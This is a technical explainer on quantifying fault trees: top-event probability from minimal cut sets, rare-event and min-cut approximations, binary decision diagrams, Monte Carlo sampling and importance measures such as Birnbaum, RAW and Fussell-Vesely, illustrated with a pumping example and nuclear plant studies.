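# Quantifying fault trees: top-event probability, binary decision diagrams and importance measures

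## How is the top event's probability calculated from minimal cut sets?

Fault tree analysis is a method for finding how a system can fail and how likely that failure is. The analyst starts from one unwanted outcome, such as the loss of cooling water to a reactor, and traces its causes back to failures of individual parts or mistakes by individual people. The method dates from 1961, when engineers applied it to a missile launch control system (Jahanian, *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, 2025). It is now routine in the nuclear, aviation and car industries.

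The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, describes a fault tree as a qualitative model that analysts can then quantify. A tree includes only the faults that lead to its chosen outcome and that the analyst finds credible, so calculations on it cannot account for causes the analyst left out.

### Events, gates and a running example

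The top event is the outcome at the top of the diagram. The basic events at the bottom are failures that the tree does not break down further, and the analyst gives each one a probability. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an AND gate occurs when all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs when at least one does. The output of a k-out-of-n gate occurs when at least k of its n inputs occur, so the gate is shorthand for an OR gate fed by AND gates, one for each combination of k inputs.

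In this example, a slightly larger version of a pumping system in the Handbook, two pumps feed a tank. The fault tree has four basic events: the main pump fails (A, probability 0.1), the standby pump fails (B, 0.05), the standby pump loses its power supply (C, 0.02), and a valve jams on the pipe that both pumps share (D, 0.001). The top event occurs if D occurs, if A and B both occur, or if A and C both occur.

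The probabilities of basic events usually come from failure rates. For a part whose faults stay hidden until the next test and whose repair takes little time, Jahanian derives the average probability that it is in a failed state as q = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), where λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. When λτ is small, q is close to λτ/2. For a sensor that fails at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and is tested every four years, q is about 0.00088.

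The standard calculation also assumes that the basic events are independent, meaning that whether one occurs does not change the probability of another. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) defends this assumption by arguing that the gates already capture all dependencies. Whether they do depends on how well the tree is built. If the standby pump only ever failed together with the main pump, A and B would occur together with probability 0.05, ten times the 0.005 found by multiplying their probabilities. Common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several parts, produces such errors.

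The tree must also be coherent, which means that an additional failure can never prevent the top event. Every tree built only from AND, OR and k-out-of-n gates is coherent, but NOT gates can make a tree non-coherent. Jahanian gives the example of a leaking gas pipe with an isolation valve. If the valve fails to close, gas can reach an ignition source and explode. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it, and if a relief valve also fails, the pipe can rupture and the gas can explode there. The isolation valve's failure can therefore lead to the first explosion but prevents the second.

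### Finding the minimal cut sets

*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines a cut set as a set of basic events that together cause the top event, and calls it minimal if no smaller set within it also causes the top event. The running example has three minimal cut sets: {D}, {A, B} and {A, C}. The set {A, B, C} is a cut set but not a minimal one, because removing either B or C leaves a set that still causes the top event.

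In a small tree, the analyst can read the minimal cut sets off the diagram. In a larger tree, the analyst writes each gate as an equation, with "+" for OR and "·" for AND, and substitutes from the top down until only basic events remain. One of the Handbook's exercises, with the letters changed, gives (X + Y + Z)·(Z + X·Y). Multiplying this out produces six products, which two rules simplify. X·X equals X, and Z + X·Z equals Z because Z alone is enough. This leaves Z + X·Y, so the minimal cut sets are {Z} and {X, Y}. Equivalent trees have the same minimal cut sets.

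The list of cut sets can also be extremely long. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets.

### Why gate-by-gate arithmetic fails

If the inputs to each gate are independent, one can calculate the top event's probability without cut sets by working up the tree one gate at a time. The output probability of an AND gate is the product of its input probabilities. For an OR gate, it is one minus the product of the probabilities that each input does not occur.

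Suppose the analyst has drawn the running example as an OR gate over D and two AND gates, one for A and B and one for A and C. The AND gates give 0.005 and 0.002, and the OR gate then gives

1 − (0.999 × 0.995 × 0.998) = 0.007983.

The true value is lower. At least one of the two pump routes occurs when A occurs together with B, C or both, which has probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.0069. Combining this with D gives 1 − (0.999 × 0.9931) = 0.0078931.

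The error arises because A sits under both AND gates. The OR formula holds only for independent inputs, and these two gates are not independent because failure of the main pump (A) makes both more likely to occur. Dang and colleagues and *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) both state that the bottom-up method is correct only when no branches share inputs.

Redrawing the tree sometimes fixes the problem. Vesely and colleagues show A·(B + C) and A·B + A·C as equivalent trees, and gate arithmetic gives the correct probability for the first, where A appears only once. But many trees, such as that of a 2-out-of-3 system, cannot be written with AND and OR gates so that each component appears only once. Computing the exact probability of an arbitrary fault tree is NP-hard, as Dang and colleagues note, so no known method is fast on every tree.

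### Inclusion-exclusion and the rare-event approximation

The top event occurs when at least one minimal cut set occurs. If events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. Adding the three products gives 0.001 + 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.008, which is slightly higher than the top event's probability because the sum counts some situations more than once. For example, when A, B and C have all failed, both {A, B} and {A, C} have occurred.

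Inclusion-exclusion removes the surplus. With M₁, M₂ and so on for the minimal cut sets,

P(top) = Σ P(Mᵢ) − Σ P(Mᵢ and Mⱼ) + Σ P(Mᵢ and Mⱼ and Mₖ) − …

where the sums run over all single cut sets, all pairs, all triples and so on. To find the probability of a pair, one multiplies the probabilities of all the basic events in either cut set, using each event once. For {A, B} with {A, C} that is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001. The pairs that include D add 0.000005 and 0.000002, and all three cut sets occur together with probability 0.0000001. The total is 0.008 − 0.000107 + 0.0000001 = 0.0078931, the exact value.

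Full inclusion-exclusion becomes impractical as the number of cut sets grows, because m cut sets require 2^m − 1 terms. Three cut sets need seven terms and twenty need over a million. SAPHIRE, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk software, offers it as an option for small problems, generally those with fewer than 50 cut sets, according to the commission's *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (2011). For longer lists, analysts approximate or use binary decision diagrams, which can give the exact value without listing cut sets.

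The rare-event approximation keeps only the first sum, here 0.008. It gets its name because when one cut set is unlikely to occur, two are much less likely to occur at once. The result is never below the exact value, because every situation that causes the top event is counted at least once in the sum.

Stopping after the second sum gives a lower bound instead. When j cut sets occur together, the first sum includes that outcome j times, and the second subtracts it once for each pair, or j(j − 1)/2 times. The net count is 1 when j is 1 or 2, 0 when j is 3, and negative for larger j. It is never more than 1, so the total cannot exceed the true probability. For the running example the lower bound is 0.007893, so the first two sums place the answer between 0.007893 and 0.008. On the Handbook's tree with 64 million cut sets, though, the second sum alone would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs.

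### The min-cut upper bound

Another approximation, which dates from the 1960s, treats the cut sets as if they were independent of one another. With Qᵢ for the probability of cut set i,

P(top) ≤ 1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂)…(1 − Qₘ).

For the running example, this bound is 0.007983. The calculation is the same as the faulty gate-by-gate one, because the analyst had drawn that tree as an OR gate over its cut sets. The result is a valid bound, although it was a mistake to take it for the exact probability.

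The formula gives an upper bound because, in a coherent tree, the occurrence of one cut set never makes another less likely, and makes it more likely if they share an event. After {A, B} has occurred, {A, C} needs only C, so its probability rises from 0.002 to 0.02. The probability that both occur is therefore 0.0001, but the formula subtracts only 0.00001 for this overlap, so its result is too high.

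The min-cut upper bound cannot exceed the rare-event sum, because its formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs, which is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. From smallest to largest, the order is the exact value, the min-cut upper bound and the rare-event sum. When no basic event appears in more than one cut set, the cut sets are independent and the min-cut upper bound is exact. If the running example had no C, its only cut sets would be {D} and {A, B}, and the formula would give the exact value, 0.005995.

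This order requires a coherent tree and independent basic events. In Jahanian's gas pipe example, with every failure probability at 0.05, the min-cut formula gives 0.0024997, slightly below the exact explosion probability of 0.0025. The two routes to an explosion can't occur together, because one requires the valve to close and the other requires it not to, but the formula still subtracts a probability for both occurring.

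The gap there is trivial, but it can grow. *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms* (Zvoncek and Nusbaumer, 2018) analyses a small tree in which one failure causes the top event by itself, and otherwise a condition determines which of two other failures would cause it. With every probability at 0.2, the exact answer is 0.36. The three combinations have probabilities of 0.2, 0.04 and 0.16, for which the min-cut formula gives 0.355, below the exact answer. Their plain sum, 0.40, is still an upper bound, as it is for any set of events, provided that the probability of each combination is right.

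SAPHIRE uses the min-cut upper bound by default. One advantage of this bound is that it never exceeds 1, whereas the rare-event sum can when analysts enter deliberately high probabilities for a first screening. But if a cut set's probability Q is around 10⁻¹⁵, the computer rounds 1 − Q to 1 and the cut set drops out of the product. With enough such cut sets, the computed bound can be too small, and the SAPHIRE manual recommends the rare-event sum in that case.

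### When the approximations become poor

In the running example, the rare-event sum is 1.4 percent too high and the min-cut upper bound is 1.1 percent too high. Epstein and Rauzy's *Can We Trust PSA?* (probabilistic safety assessment) gives an example where both approximations are less accurate. Its system has six components, each with a failure probability of 0.1, and fails when any three of them fail. It has 20 minimal cut sets, each with probability 0.001.

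| Calculation | Running example | 3-out-of-6 system |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from two sums | 0.007893 | 0.01009 |
| Exact value | 0.0078931 | 0.01585 |
| Min-cut upper bound | 0.007983 | 0.01981 |
| Rare-event sum | 0.008 | 0.02 |

The rare-event sum is now 26 percent too high and the lower bound 36 percent too low because of repeated counting. When four components have failed, four of the cut sets have occurred at once; with five failures, ten have occurred, and with six, all twenty. Four or more failures have a combined probability of only 0.00127 but contribute 0.00542 to the sum.

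A common rule of thumb, given by Vesely and colleagues, is that the rare-event approximation should be within about 10 percent of the true value when the system's failure probability is below 0.1. The 3-out-of-6 system's failure probability is well below 0.1, yet the approximation is off by more than 20 percent. The rule can fail like this when cut sets share events; without shared events, the approximation is at most about 5 percent too high. In an example from the SAPHIRE manual, two cut sets with probabilities of 0.07 and 0.04 have one event in common. The exact answer is 0.096, the min-cut upper bound is 0.107 and the sum is 0.11.

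The probabilities of the basic events are a better guide to whether the rare-event approximation is accurate. Epstein and Rauzy put the limit at about 0.01 and warn that a large number of cut sets can also make the result inaccurate. If each of the six components failed with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the rare-event sum would be only 2.3 percent too high.

Using the min-cut upper bound instead of the plain sum reduces the error only slightly. Collet (1996), in *Some remarks on rare-event approximation*, called the improvement negligible, and on the 3-out-of-6 system it removes less than a twentieth of the overestimate. The bound corrects for independent cut sets occurring together by chance, but nearly all of the error comes from basic events that the cut sets share.

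### Truncation

Both approximations require a complete list of minimal cut sets, which computers may be unable to produce for a large tree. Analysts therefore truncate the list by discarding cut sets whose probability falls below a chosen cutoff, or those with more than a chosen number of events. The software can discard a cut set before building it in full. Each added event multiplies the probability by at most one, so a partial combination below the cutoff stays below it.

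Leaving out cut sets lowers the calculated probability, which is dangerous in a safety calculation because it can understate the risk. With a cutoff of 0.0015, the running example would lose {D}, the only single failure that causes the top event, and the rare-event sum would drop to 0.007, below the exact 0.0078931. After truncation, neither the sum nor the min-cut formula is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the exact probability.

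A low cutoff does not guarantee a small error, because the error depends on the total probability of the discarded cut sets. Epstein and Rauzy imagine an analysis that keeps a thousand cut sets of probability 10⁻⁹ and drops a million of probability 10⁻¹¹. The reported figure is 10⁻⁶, while the full sum is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times as much. They think most practitioners largely ignore the problem.

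Truncating by size has another drawback, which is that a long cut set of likely failures can be more probable than a short one of unlikely failures. Kervegant, Limnios and colleagues point this out in *Évaluation probabiliste approchée des grands arbres de défaillance* (1992), where they looked for an upper limit on what such truncation leaves out. An earlier method by R. P. Hughes (1986) in effect treats every combination of k basic events as a cut set, which is safe but can be far too pessimistic. Kervegant and colleagues instead used the maximum number and maximum length of the cut sets, which fault tree software often supplies.

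On one test tree, this cut the largest possible error from 590 percent to 0.69 percent. On a second tree, truncated to cut sets of one or two events, Hughes's method bounded the top-event probability between 0.00087 and 0.0214. The new method narrowed the range to between 0.00091 and 0.0024 after the analysts also split the tree around one important event. The exact value was 0.00092, so the original truncated estimate was about 5 percent too low, but neither method could have guaranteed that accuracy.

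## How do binary decision diagrams give an exact answer, and when is one needed?

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that encodes a yes-or-no function by testing its variables in a fixed order and sharing repeated parts. For a fault tree, the variables are the basic events, and the function is 1 if the top event occurs and 0 if it does not. A BDD can give the exact probability of the top event without a list of cut sets, but the diagram for a large tree can exceed a computer's memory, so analysts have to decide when an exact answer is worth the effort.

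Randal Bryant introduced BDDs in their modern form in 1986, for work on logic circuits. According to Rauzy's *Binary Decision Diagrams for Reliability Studies* (2008), two 1993 papers brought BDDs into fault tree analysis, one by Coudert and Madre and the other by Rauzy himself. Rauzy's 1993 paper gave the method for calculating the top event's probability from the diagram.

### Building the diagram

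The construction uses Shannon decomposition, which splits a function according to one of its variables:

F = v·F₁ + (not v)·F₀

Here F₁ is what remains of F when v occurs, and F₀ is what remains when it does not. In the running example, if D occurs, the top event occurs whatever happens to the pumps, so F₁ is 1. If D does not occur, the top event requires both A and either B or C, so F₀ is A·(B + C). The software next splits F₀ on A, then B, then C.

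The full branching tree for four events has 15 tests and 16 end points, with one end point for each combination of events. Two rules shrink it. The first deletes any test whose two branches lead to the same place. It removes all seven tests below "D occurs", because the top event has already happened. The second merges identical parts of the diagram, so the software stores each part once. Together, the rules reduce the running example to four tests, one per event, plus the end points 0 and 1.

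Merging matters more in the 3-out-of-6 system. Whether that system fails depends only on how many components have failed, not which ones, so branches with the same number of failures at the same stage merge. The full tree has 63 tests and the diagram has 12, fewer than the system's 20 minimal cut sets. A system of 30 components that fails when any 15 of them do has about 155 million minimal cut sets, but its diagram has only 240 tests.

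For a given order of events, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. Equivalent fault trees therefore give the same diagram, even if event A appears twice in one tree and once in another. The gate-by-gate arithmetic went wrong because A was repeated.

Software starts with a one-test diagram for each basic event and works up the fault tree, combining diagrams at each gate. This avoids first building the full decision tree, which has 2ⁿ end points for n events. To combine two diagrams, the software takes whichever event comes first in the order, combines the two branches where that event occurs, combines the two where it does not, and repeats this further down. If only one of the diagrams tests the event, the other enters both branches unchanged. For example, if an AND gate joins A to the diagram for B + C, the result is "1 and (B + C)", which equals B + C, when A occurs, and 0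 when it does not.

The software keeps one table of every node, to prevent duplicates, and another of finished combinations, to avoid repeating them. Combining two diagrams at a gate then takes work at most proportional to the product of their sizes, but the diagram can still grow exponentially over many gates.

### Calculating the probability

At each test the event either occurs or does not. The two branches can never happen together, so their probabilities add without any correction for overlap:

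P(node) = p × P(then-branch) + (1 − p) × P(else-branch)

Here p is the probability of the event that the node tests. The then-branch applies if the event occurs and the else-branch if it does not. The end points have probabilities 1 and 0. In the running example, with the events in the order D, A, B, C, the calculation moves up from the bottom row.

| Node | If the event occurs | If it does not | P(node) |
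|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | node A | 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0069 = 0.0078931 |
| A | node B | 0 | 0.1 × 0.069 = 0.0069 |
| B | 1 | node C | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

The result is the same exact value that inclusion-exclusion gave. The software calculates each node once and stores the answer, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The 3-out-of-6 system takes 12 steps, one per node, to reach 0.01585, whereas inclusion-exclusion over its 20 cut sets has more than a million terms. Two more passes, with one event's probability set to 1 and then to 0, give the conditional probabilities that analysts use to calculate its importance measures.

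Only the arithmetic is exact. The recursion still assumes that the basic events are independent, because it uses the same probability p for each event regardless of which events higher in the diagram have occurred.

### Why the order of events matters

Suppose a system has n redundant pairs of components, and losing both members of any pair causes the top event. If the diagram tests partners one after the other, it has 2n + 2 nodes, counting the two end points. If it tests one member of every pair before any of their partners, it has 2^(n+1) nodes. In that order, each of the 2ⁿ combinations of failures among the first members leaves a different set of partners whose failure could cause the top event, so none of those branches can merge. With 10 pairs, the good order gives 22 nodes and the bad one 2,048. With 20 pairs, they give 42 and about 2.1 million.

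The cut set list for 20 pairs has only 20 entries. These cut sets share no events, so the min-cut upper bound is exact, and a badly ordered BDD would take far more computation to reach the same answer.

Finding the best order for the basic events is NP-complete, so software relies on rules of thumb. A common one is to take them from left to right as they appear in the fault tree, which tends to keep related events together. Rauzy warns that such a rule may be very efficient on one tree and quite bad on another. As a remedy, he describes having the software randomly shuffle the gates' inputs and start again whenever a diagram exceeds a time or memory limit.

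Another method, called sifting, changes the order during construction. The software moves each event in turn up and down the order and leaves it where the diagram is smallest. Rauzy considered this much too slow for large reliability models, but it worked better in a study of a Swiss nuclear plant.

### The Leibstadt model

Nusbaumer (2007), in *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, applied BDDs to the risk model of the Leibstadt nuclear power plant, which sponsored the research. He reasoned that many events in such a model are related, such as a component's failure to start and its failure to run, and that sifting should move related events as a group. He also replaced self-contained parts of the fault tree with single events until the rest of the diagram was complete.

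For the low-pressure core spray system, one of the plant's emergency cooling systems, the left-to-right order gave a diagram with 206,503 nodes, which sifting in groups reduced to 3,050. For another cooling system, the left-to-right order produced no diagram, while his best method gave one with 21,177 nodes. He then built a diagram for a complete accident sequence, covering reactor shutdown and all eight emergency cooling systems with their supporting equipment. It had 1,781,100 nodes and took 11 hours of computing time.

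Nusbaumer checked the conventional method against the exact values. He calculated rare-event sums from cut sets, with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴, for internal failures, which begin inside the plant rather than with an outside event such as an earthquake.

| Part of the plant | Basic events | Cut-set result | Exact result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure core spray | 569 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.03% |
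| Two residual heat removal systems | 1,946 | 7.83 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.77 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.72% |
| All emergency cooling | 3,650 | 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.20 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.05% |

An overestimate of 5 percent is unlikely to change a safety decision, so the plant could have managed without a BDD for internal failures. The error may be larger at other plants. Nusbaumer points out that the Leibstadt modellers deliberately used as few high probabilities as possible, whereas modellers elsewhere often give events a value such as 0.9 as a numerical trick.

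### High probabilities

When Nusbaumer simulated earthquakes, however, the cut-set results differed significantly from the exact ones. The stronger the shaking, the more likely each component is to fail. He concluded that the cut-set method fails for external events such as earthquakes and for the later stages of an accident, after damage to the reactor core, where analysts also work with high probabilities.

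The 3-out-of-6 system shows how large the error can be. If each component fails with probability 0.5, the exact answer is 0.66. The min-cut upper bound is 0.93, and the rare-event sum is 2.5, which is impossible for a probability.

Epstein and Rauzy were more critical of the cut-set method in *Can we trust PRA?* (2005), on probabilistic risk assessment. They used BDDs to quantify all 181 accident sequences of a large nuclear model and compared the results with those from cut sets. They wrote that the cut-set method "gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases". The errors affected the sequence frequencies and, to a lesser extent, the ranking of components. Epstein and Rauzy cautioned against drawing definitive conclusions from a single model, and the small errors at Leibstadt support that caution.

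### Success branches

Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how cut-set software treats systems that work. Nuclear analysts combine fault trees with an event tree, which starts from an event such as a broken pipe and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. If one system fails and the next works, the formula for the sequence contains a NOT and is usually non-coherent.

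Minimal cut sets normally list only the failures that occur, so they leave out this information. Rauzy uses the formula F = a·b + (not a)·c, which has the same structure as the gas pipe example: if a occurs, b causes the top event, and otherwise c does. With all three probabilities at 0.1, the exact answer is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. A BDD gives this answer because its else-branch multiplies by 1 − p. The minimal cut sets, {a, b} and {c}, omit the condition that a must not occur, so the probability that at least one of them occurs is higher, at 0.109, and the rare-event sum is 0.11.

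Leaving out "not a" causes only a modest error here because "not a" is likely. If a had a probability of 0.9, the exact answer would still be 0.10, but the cut sets would give 0.181, and adding their probabilities would give 0.19.

For a sequence in which one system fails and another works, software partly corrects the cut-set answer by deleting any of the first system's cut sets that would also make the second fail. Suppose the first system fails if x or y occurs, and the second fails if x or z occurs, where x is the loss of a shared power supply. Deleting {x} leaves only {y}, but the exact sequence also requires that neither x nor z occurs. If every event has a probability of 0.01, the cut-set answer is 0.01 and the exact answer is about 0.0098. If every probability is 0.5, as might happen in a severe earthquake, the answers are 0.5 and 0.125.

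### What current software does

Many programs use decision diagrams without calculating an exact result. In his 2008 review, Rauzy described the usual approach to large nuclear models, which stores the cut sets in a variant called a zero-suppressed BDD. This makes a huge list compact, but the recursion becomes

P(node) = p × P(then-branch) + P(else-branch)

without the factor (1 − p). On the running example it gives 0.02 for C, 0.07 for B, 0.007 for A and 0.008 for D, which is the rare-event sum.

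Cut sets can work well when components are reliable, because combinations of many failures are then too improbable to matter. In *Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (2018), Rauzy tested his own cut-set program on three nuclear models with between 1,733 and 2,816 basic events. On an ordinary PC, it handled millions of cut sets within seconds, and he lowered the cutoff until the top event's probability stabilized. He did not compare the results with exact values. He also noted that a BDD may not fit into memory once a model has several hundred basic events.

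RiskSpectrum, a commercial program for nuclear risk assessment, uses both methods on a finished list of minimal cut sets. It builds a BDD from the dominant cut sets, which account for nearly all of the probability, and applies the min-cut upper bound to the rest. It then combines the two results as Q₁ + (1 − Q₁) × Q₂, where Q₁ comes from the BDD and Q₂ from the remainder. Its developers, Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, describe this procedure in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (2026).

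The BDD corrects for shared events only among the cut sets that go into it. If {D} and {A, B} went into the BDD and {A, C} into the remainder, the running example would give 0.005995 + 0.994005 × 0.002 = 0.007983. This is the same as the min-cut upper bound for the whole list, because A appears in both the BDD and the remainder. Normally the remainder is too small for this to matter. But the BDD also cannot restore cut sets that truncation has already removed, so the total may still be too low.

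Strong earthquakes are also difficult for this method because so many cut sets have high probabilities that no small group dominates. A BDD covering enough of them could exceed the node limit, in which case the program moves more cut sets into the remainder. If the BDD and the remainder both contain events that exclude one another, the program has to add the two results, and the total can be less accurate than the min-cut upper bound alone.

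The 2026 paper proposes grouping most of the remaining cut sets into modules and inserting each module into the BDD as if it were a single event. Bäckström and colleagues justify this algebraically but report no trial on a plant model. They add that a slight overestimate is not necessarily a major concern when the probability of core damage after an earthquake is already 0.8 or higher.

### Direct Monte Carlo sampling

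Monte Carlo sampling estimates the top-event probability without cut sets or a diagram. In each trial, the computer randomly selects which basic events occur, works through the gates and records whether the top event occurs. The estimate is the share of trials in which the top event occurs. Shared events and NOT gates cause no difficulty, because each trial evaluates the tree for one specific combination of failures.

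The drawback of sampling is that a rare top event requires many trials. For N trials and a small top-event probability P, the relative standard error is about 1/√(N·P), so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 occurrences of the top event. The running example would need about 13,000 trials, a top event with probability 10⁻⁶ would need 10⁸, and the Leibstadt accident sequence would need about 4.5 billion. Sampling needs far fewer trials in a strong earthquake. If the top event's probability is 0.8, 2,500 trials bring the error down to 1 percent.

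The trials are independent, so suitable hardware can run many of them at once. A 64-bit processor can pack 64 trials into one number, one per bit, and evaluate a two-input AND gate for all of them in a single instruction. The 10⁸ trials then take about 1.6 million passes through the tree, and a graphics processor can run many of those passes at the same time. However, this speeds up the calculation only by a fixed factor, and estimating the probability of a top event that is a hundred times rarer still takes a hundred times as many trials.

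## Which basic events matter most, and why do the measures disagree?

An engineer who knows that the pumping system fails with probability 0.0078931 still has to decide which parts to improve and which to inspect most carefully. Importance measures help by giving each basic event a number for its effect on, or contribution to, the top-event probability. The five measures in common use can rank the events very differently. In the running example, the jammed valve (D) comes first on two and last on the other three.

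### Five measures

In the formulas below, e is a basic event and p is its probability. "P(top if e)" is the top event's probability when e is certain to occur, and "P(top if not e)" is the top event's probability when e cannot occur.

| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | How much does the top event's probability depend on whether e occurs? | P(top if e) − P(top if not e) |
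| Criticality importance | If the top event has occurred, how likely is it that e has occurred and that repairing e alone would end it? | p × Birnbaum / P(top) |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | If the top event has occurred, how likely is it that a minimal cut set containing e has occurred? | P(some cut set containing e occurs) / P(top) |
| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | By what factor would the top event's probability rise if e were certain? | P(top if e) / P(top) |
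| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | By what factor would it fall if e were impossible? | P(top) / P(top if not e) |

Four of these are closely related. If the basic events are independent,

P(top) = P(top if not e) + p × Birnbaum.

Dividing by P(top) shows that P(top if not e) / P(top) equals 1 − criticality, and therefore

RRW = 1 / (1 − criticality).

Criticality and RRW always rank events in the same order. The same reasoning from the other end gives P(top if e) = P(top) + (1 − p) × Birnbaum, and therefore

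RAW = 1 + (1 − p) × Birnbaum / P(top).

For the running example, the values are:

| Event | p | P(top if e) | P(top if not e) | Birnbaum | Criticality | Fussell-Vesely | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, main pump | 0.1 | 0.0699 | 0.0010 | 0.069 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 8.9 | 7.89 |
| B, standby pump | 0.05 | 0.1009 | 0.0030 | 0.098 | 0.620 | 0.633 | 12.8 | 2.63 |
| C, standby power | 0.02 | 0.1009 | 0.0060 | 0.095 | 0.240 | 0.253 | 12.8 | 1.32 |
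| D, valve | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0069 | 0.993 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 126.7 | 1.14 |

### Why the rankings reverse

D causes the top event by itself, so its RAW is as high as any event's could be in this system. But it occurs in only one case in a thousand, so it contributes little to the present risk. A causes the top event only in combination with another failure, but it is common and belongs to two of the three cut sets, and those two account for most of the risk. Combining the formulas gives RAW − 1 = criticality × (1 − p)/p. The factor (1 − p)/p is 999 for D and 9 for A.

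B and C have the same RAW because either one disables the standby pump, and once it is disabled the cause no longer matters. Their Fussell-Vesely values differ because B is more likely. *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2025) gives a similar example with two redundant lines, each containing a pump and a valve. All four components have a RAW of 8.84, but the Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.61 for the pumps, which fail more often, and 0.41 for the valves.

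A has the lowest Birnbaum importance because this measure depends only on the other events. The main pump's failure matters only when the standby pump is unavailable, which has probability 0.069, whereas the standby pump's failure matters when the main pump is down, which has probability 0.1. Rausand shows in his lecture slides *Component Importance* that the more reliable of two parallel components always has the higher Birnbaum importance, and he concludes that engineers should improve that component. His advice assumes that the same absolute reduction in failure probability is available for both. Reducing B's probability by 0.01 lowers the top event's probability by 0.00098, compared with 0.00069 for A. But if engineers can cut either probability by a tenth, improving A lowers the top event's probability more, by 0.00069 compared with 0.00049 for B.

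### Which decision each measure suits

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) proposed RRW for choosing improvements and RAW for deciding where to concentrate maintenance and reliability assurance. In the running example, a perfect main pump would remove 87 percent of the risk and a perfect valve only 13 percent, so upgrade money should go to the pump. The valve's high RAW is a reason to keep inspecting it, even though it rarely fails.

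Both measures describe extreme cases. If inspections lapsed and the valve became ten times as likely to jam, the top event's probability would roughly double, far short of the 126.7-fold increase in the table. No real pump is perfect, so Rausand suggests recalculating the top event's probability with the best component available. A main pump with a failure probability of 0.05 would remove 44 percent of the risk.

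Criticality is useful for finding faults after a breakdown. If water stops reaching the tank, there is an 87 percent chance that the main pump has failed and that repairing it alone would restore the flow.

Rausand recommends starting with rough estimates and then collecting better failure data for the components with the highest Birnbaum importance. Criticality is a better guide when the estimates may be wrong by some factor, as failure rates often are, because doubling an event's probability raises the top event's probability by exactly the event's criticality, which is 87 percent for A and 13 percent for D.

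Analysts often use two measures together, usually RAW and Fussell-Vesely. In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä (2014) compared these with a second pair, Birnbaum importance and failure probability. The second pair has the advantage of separating an event's likelihood from its effect, which the other measures combine.

### The dispute over Fussell-Vesely

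Rauzy objects that Fussell-Vesely importance has no interpretation as a system state. Criticality has one, because it counts the states in which e has occurred and the top event would end without it. Fussell-Vesely also counts some states in which e makes no difference. If A, B and C have all failed, the cut set {A, B} has occurred and the state counts towards B's importance, but repairing B would not end the top event because A and C are enough to cause it. This is why B's Fussell-Vesely value, 0.633, is higher than its criticality, 0.620.

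Fussell-Vesely importance and criticality coincide under the rare-event approximation. The approximation adds up the cut set probabilities, so making e impossible removes exactly the cut sets that contain it. Both measures then give 0.005/0.008 = 0.625 for B. They remain close when failures are rare, but can differ substantially when failures are common. In a 2-out-of-3 system whose components each fail with probability 0.5, every component has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.75 and a criticality of 0.5.

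In *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) use the 2-out-of-3 system to argue for the criticality measure, which they call fractional contribution. They would keep Fussell-Vesely for quick approximations and comparisons with older results. Their program, RiskSpectrum, currently reports both, and they plan to relabel the Fussell-Vesely value as "historical".

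The name "Fussell-Vesely importance" is also used for two different measures. Borgonovo and Smith define it as the probability that a component has failed given that the system has, which equals p × RAW and would be 0.639 for B. *Development of Importance Measures Reflecting the Risk Triplet* (2025) applies the name to the criticality formula, which can give a negative value when a failure makes the top event less likely. In the paper's simulation of a water tank, a second pump's failure to start kept the water level from changing further, so the valve had no more occasions to fail and the tank was less likely to run dry.

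### Calculating the measures from one diagram

A single BDD is enough to calculate every measure except the cut-set version of Fussell-Vesely. Setting B's probability to 1 makes the value at the node for B equal to 1, the value at the node for A equal to 0.1, and the value at the node for D equal to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.1009, which is P(top if B). Setting it to 0 gives a top-event probability of 0.002998.

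Rauzy also describes how to compute the Birnbaum importance in one pass. At the node for B, the software subtracts the else-branch's probability from the then-branch's, which gives 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. It then moves up through the diagram, weighting the branches as usual, and gets 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 at A and 0.999 × 0.098 = 0.097902 at D. Criticality, RAW and RRW can be calculated from this number together with p and P(top). Rauzy adds that most practitioners and regulators ignore the differences between exact and cut-set rankings.

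An analyst who has already run a Monte Carlo simulation can estimate the measures from the same trials. Borgonovo and Smith took the trials in which a component failed and counted how often the system also failed. From 50,000 trials they estimated a pump's RAW at 8.88, close to the exact value of 8.84. However, an event with probability 10⁻⁵ would probably not occur in that many trials.

### Groups of events

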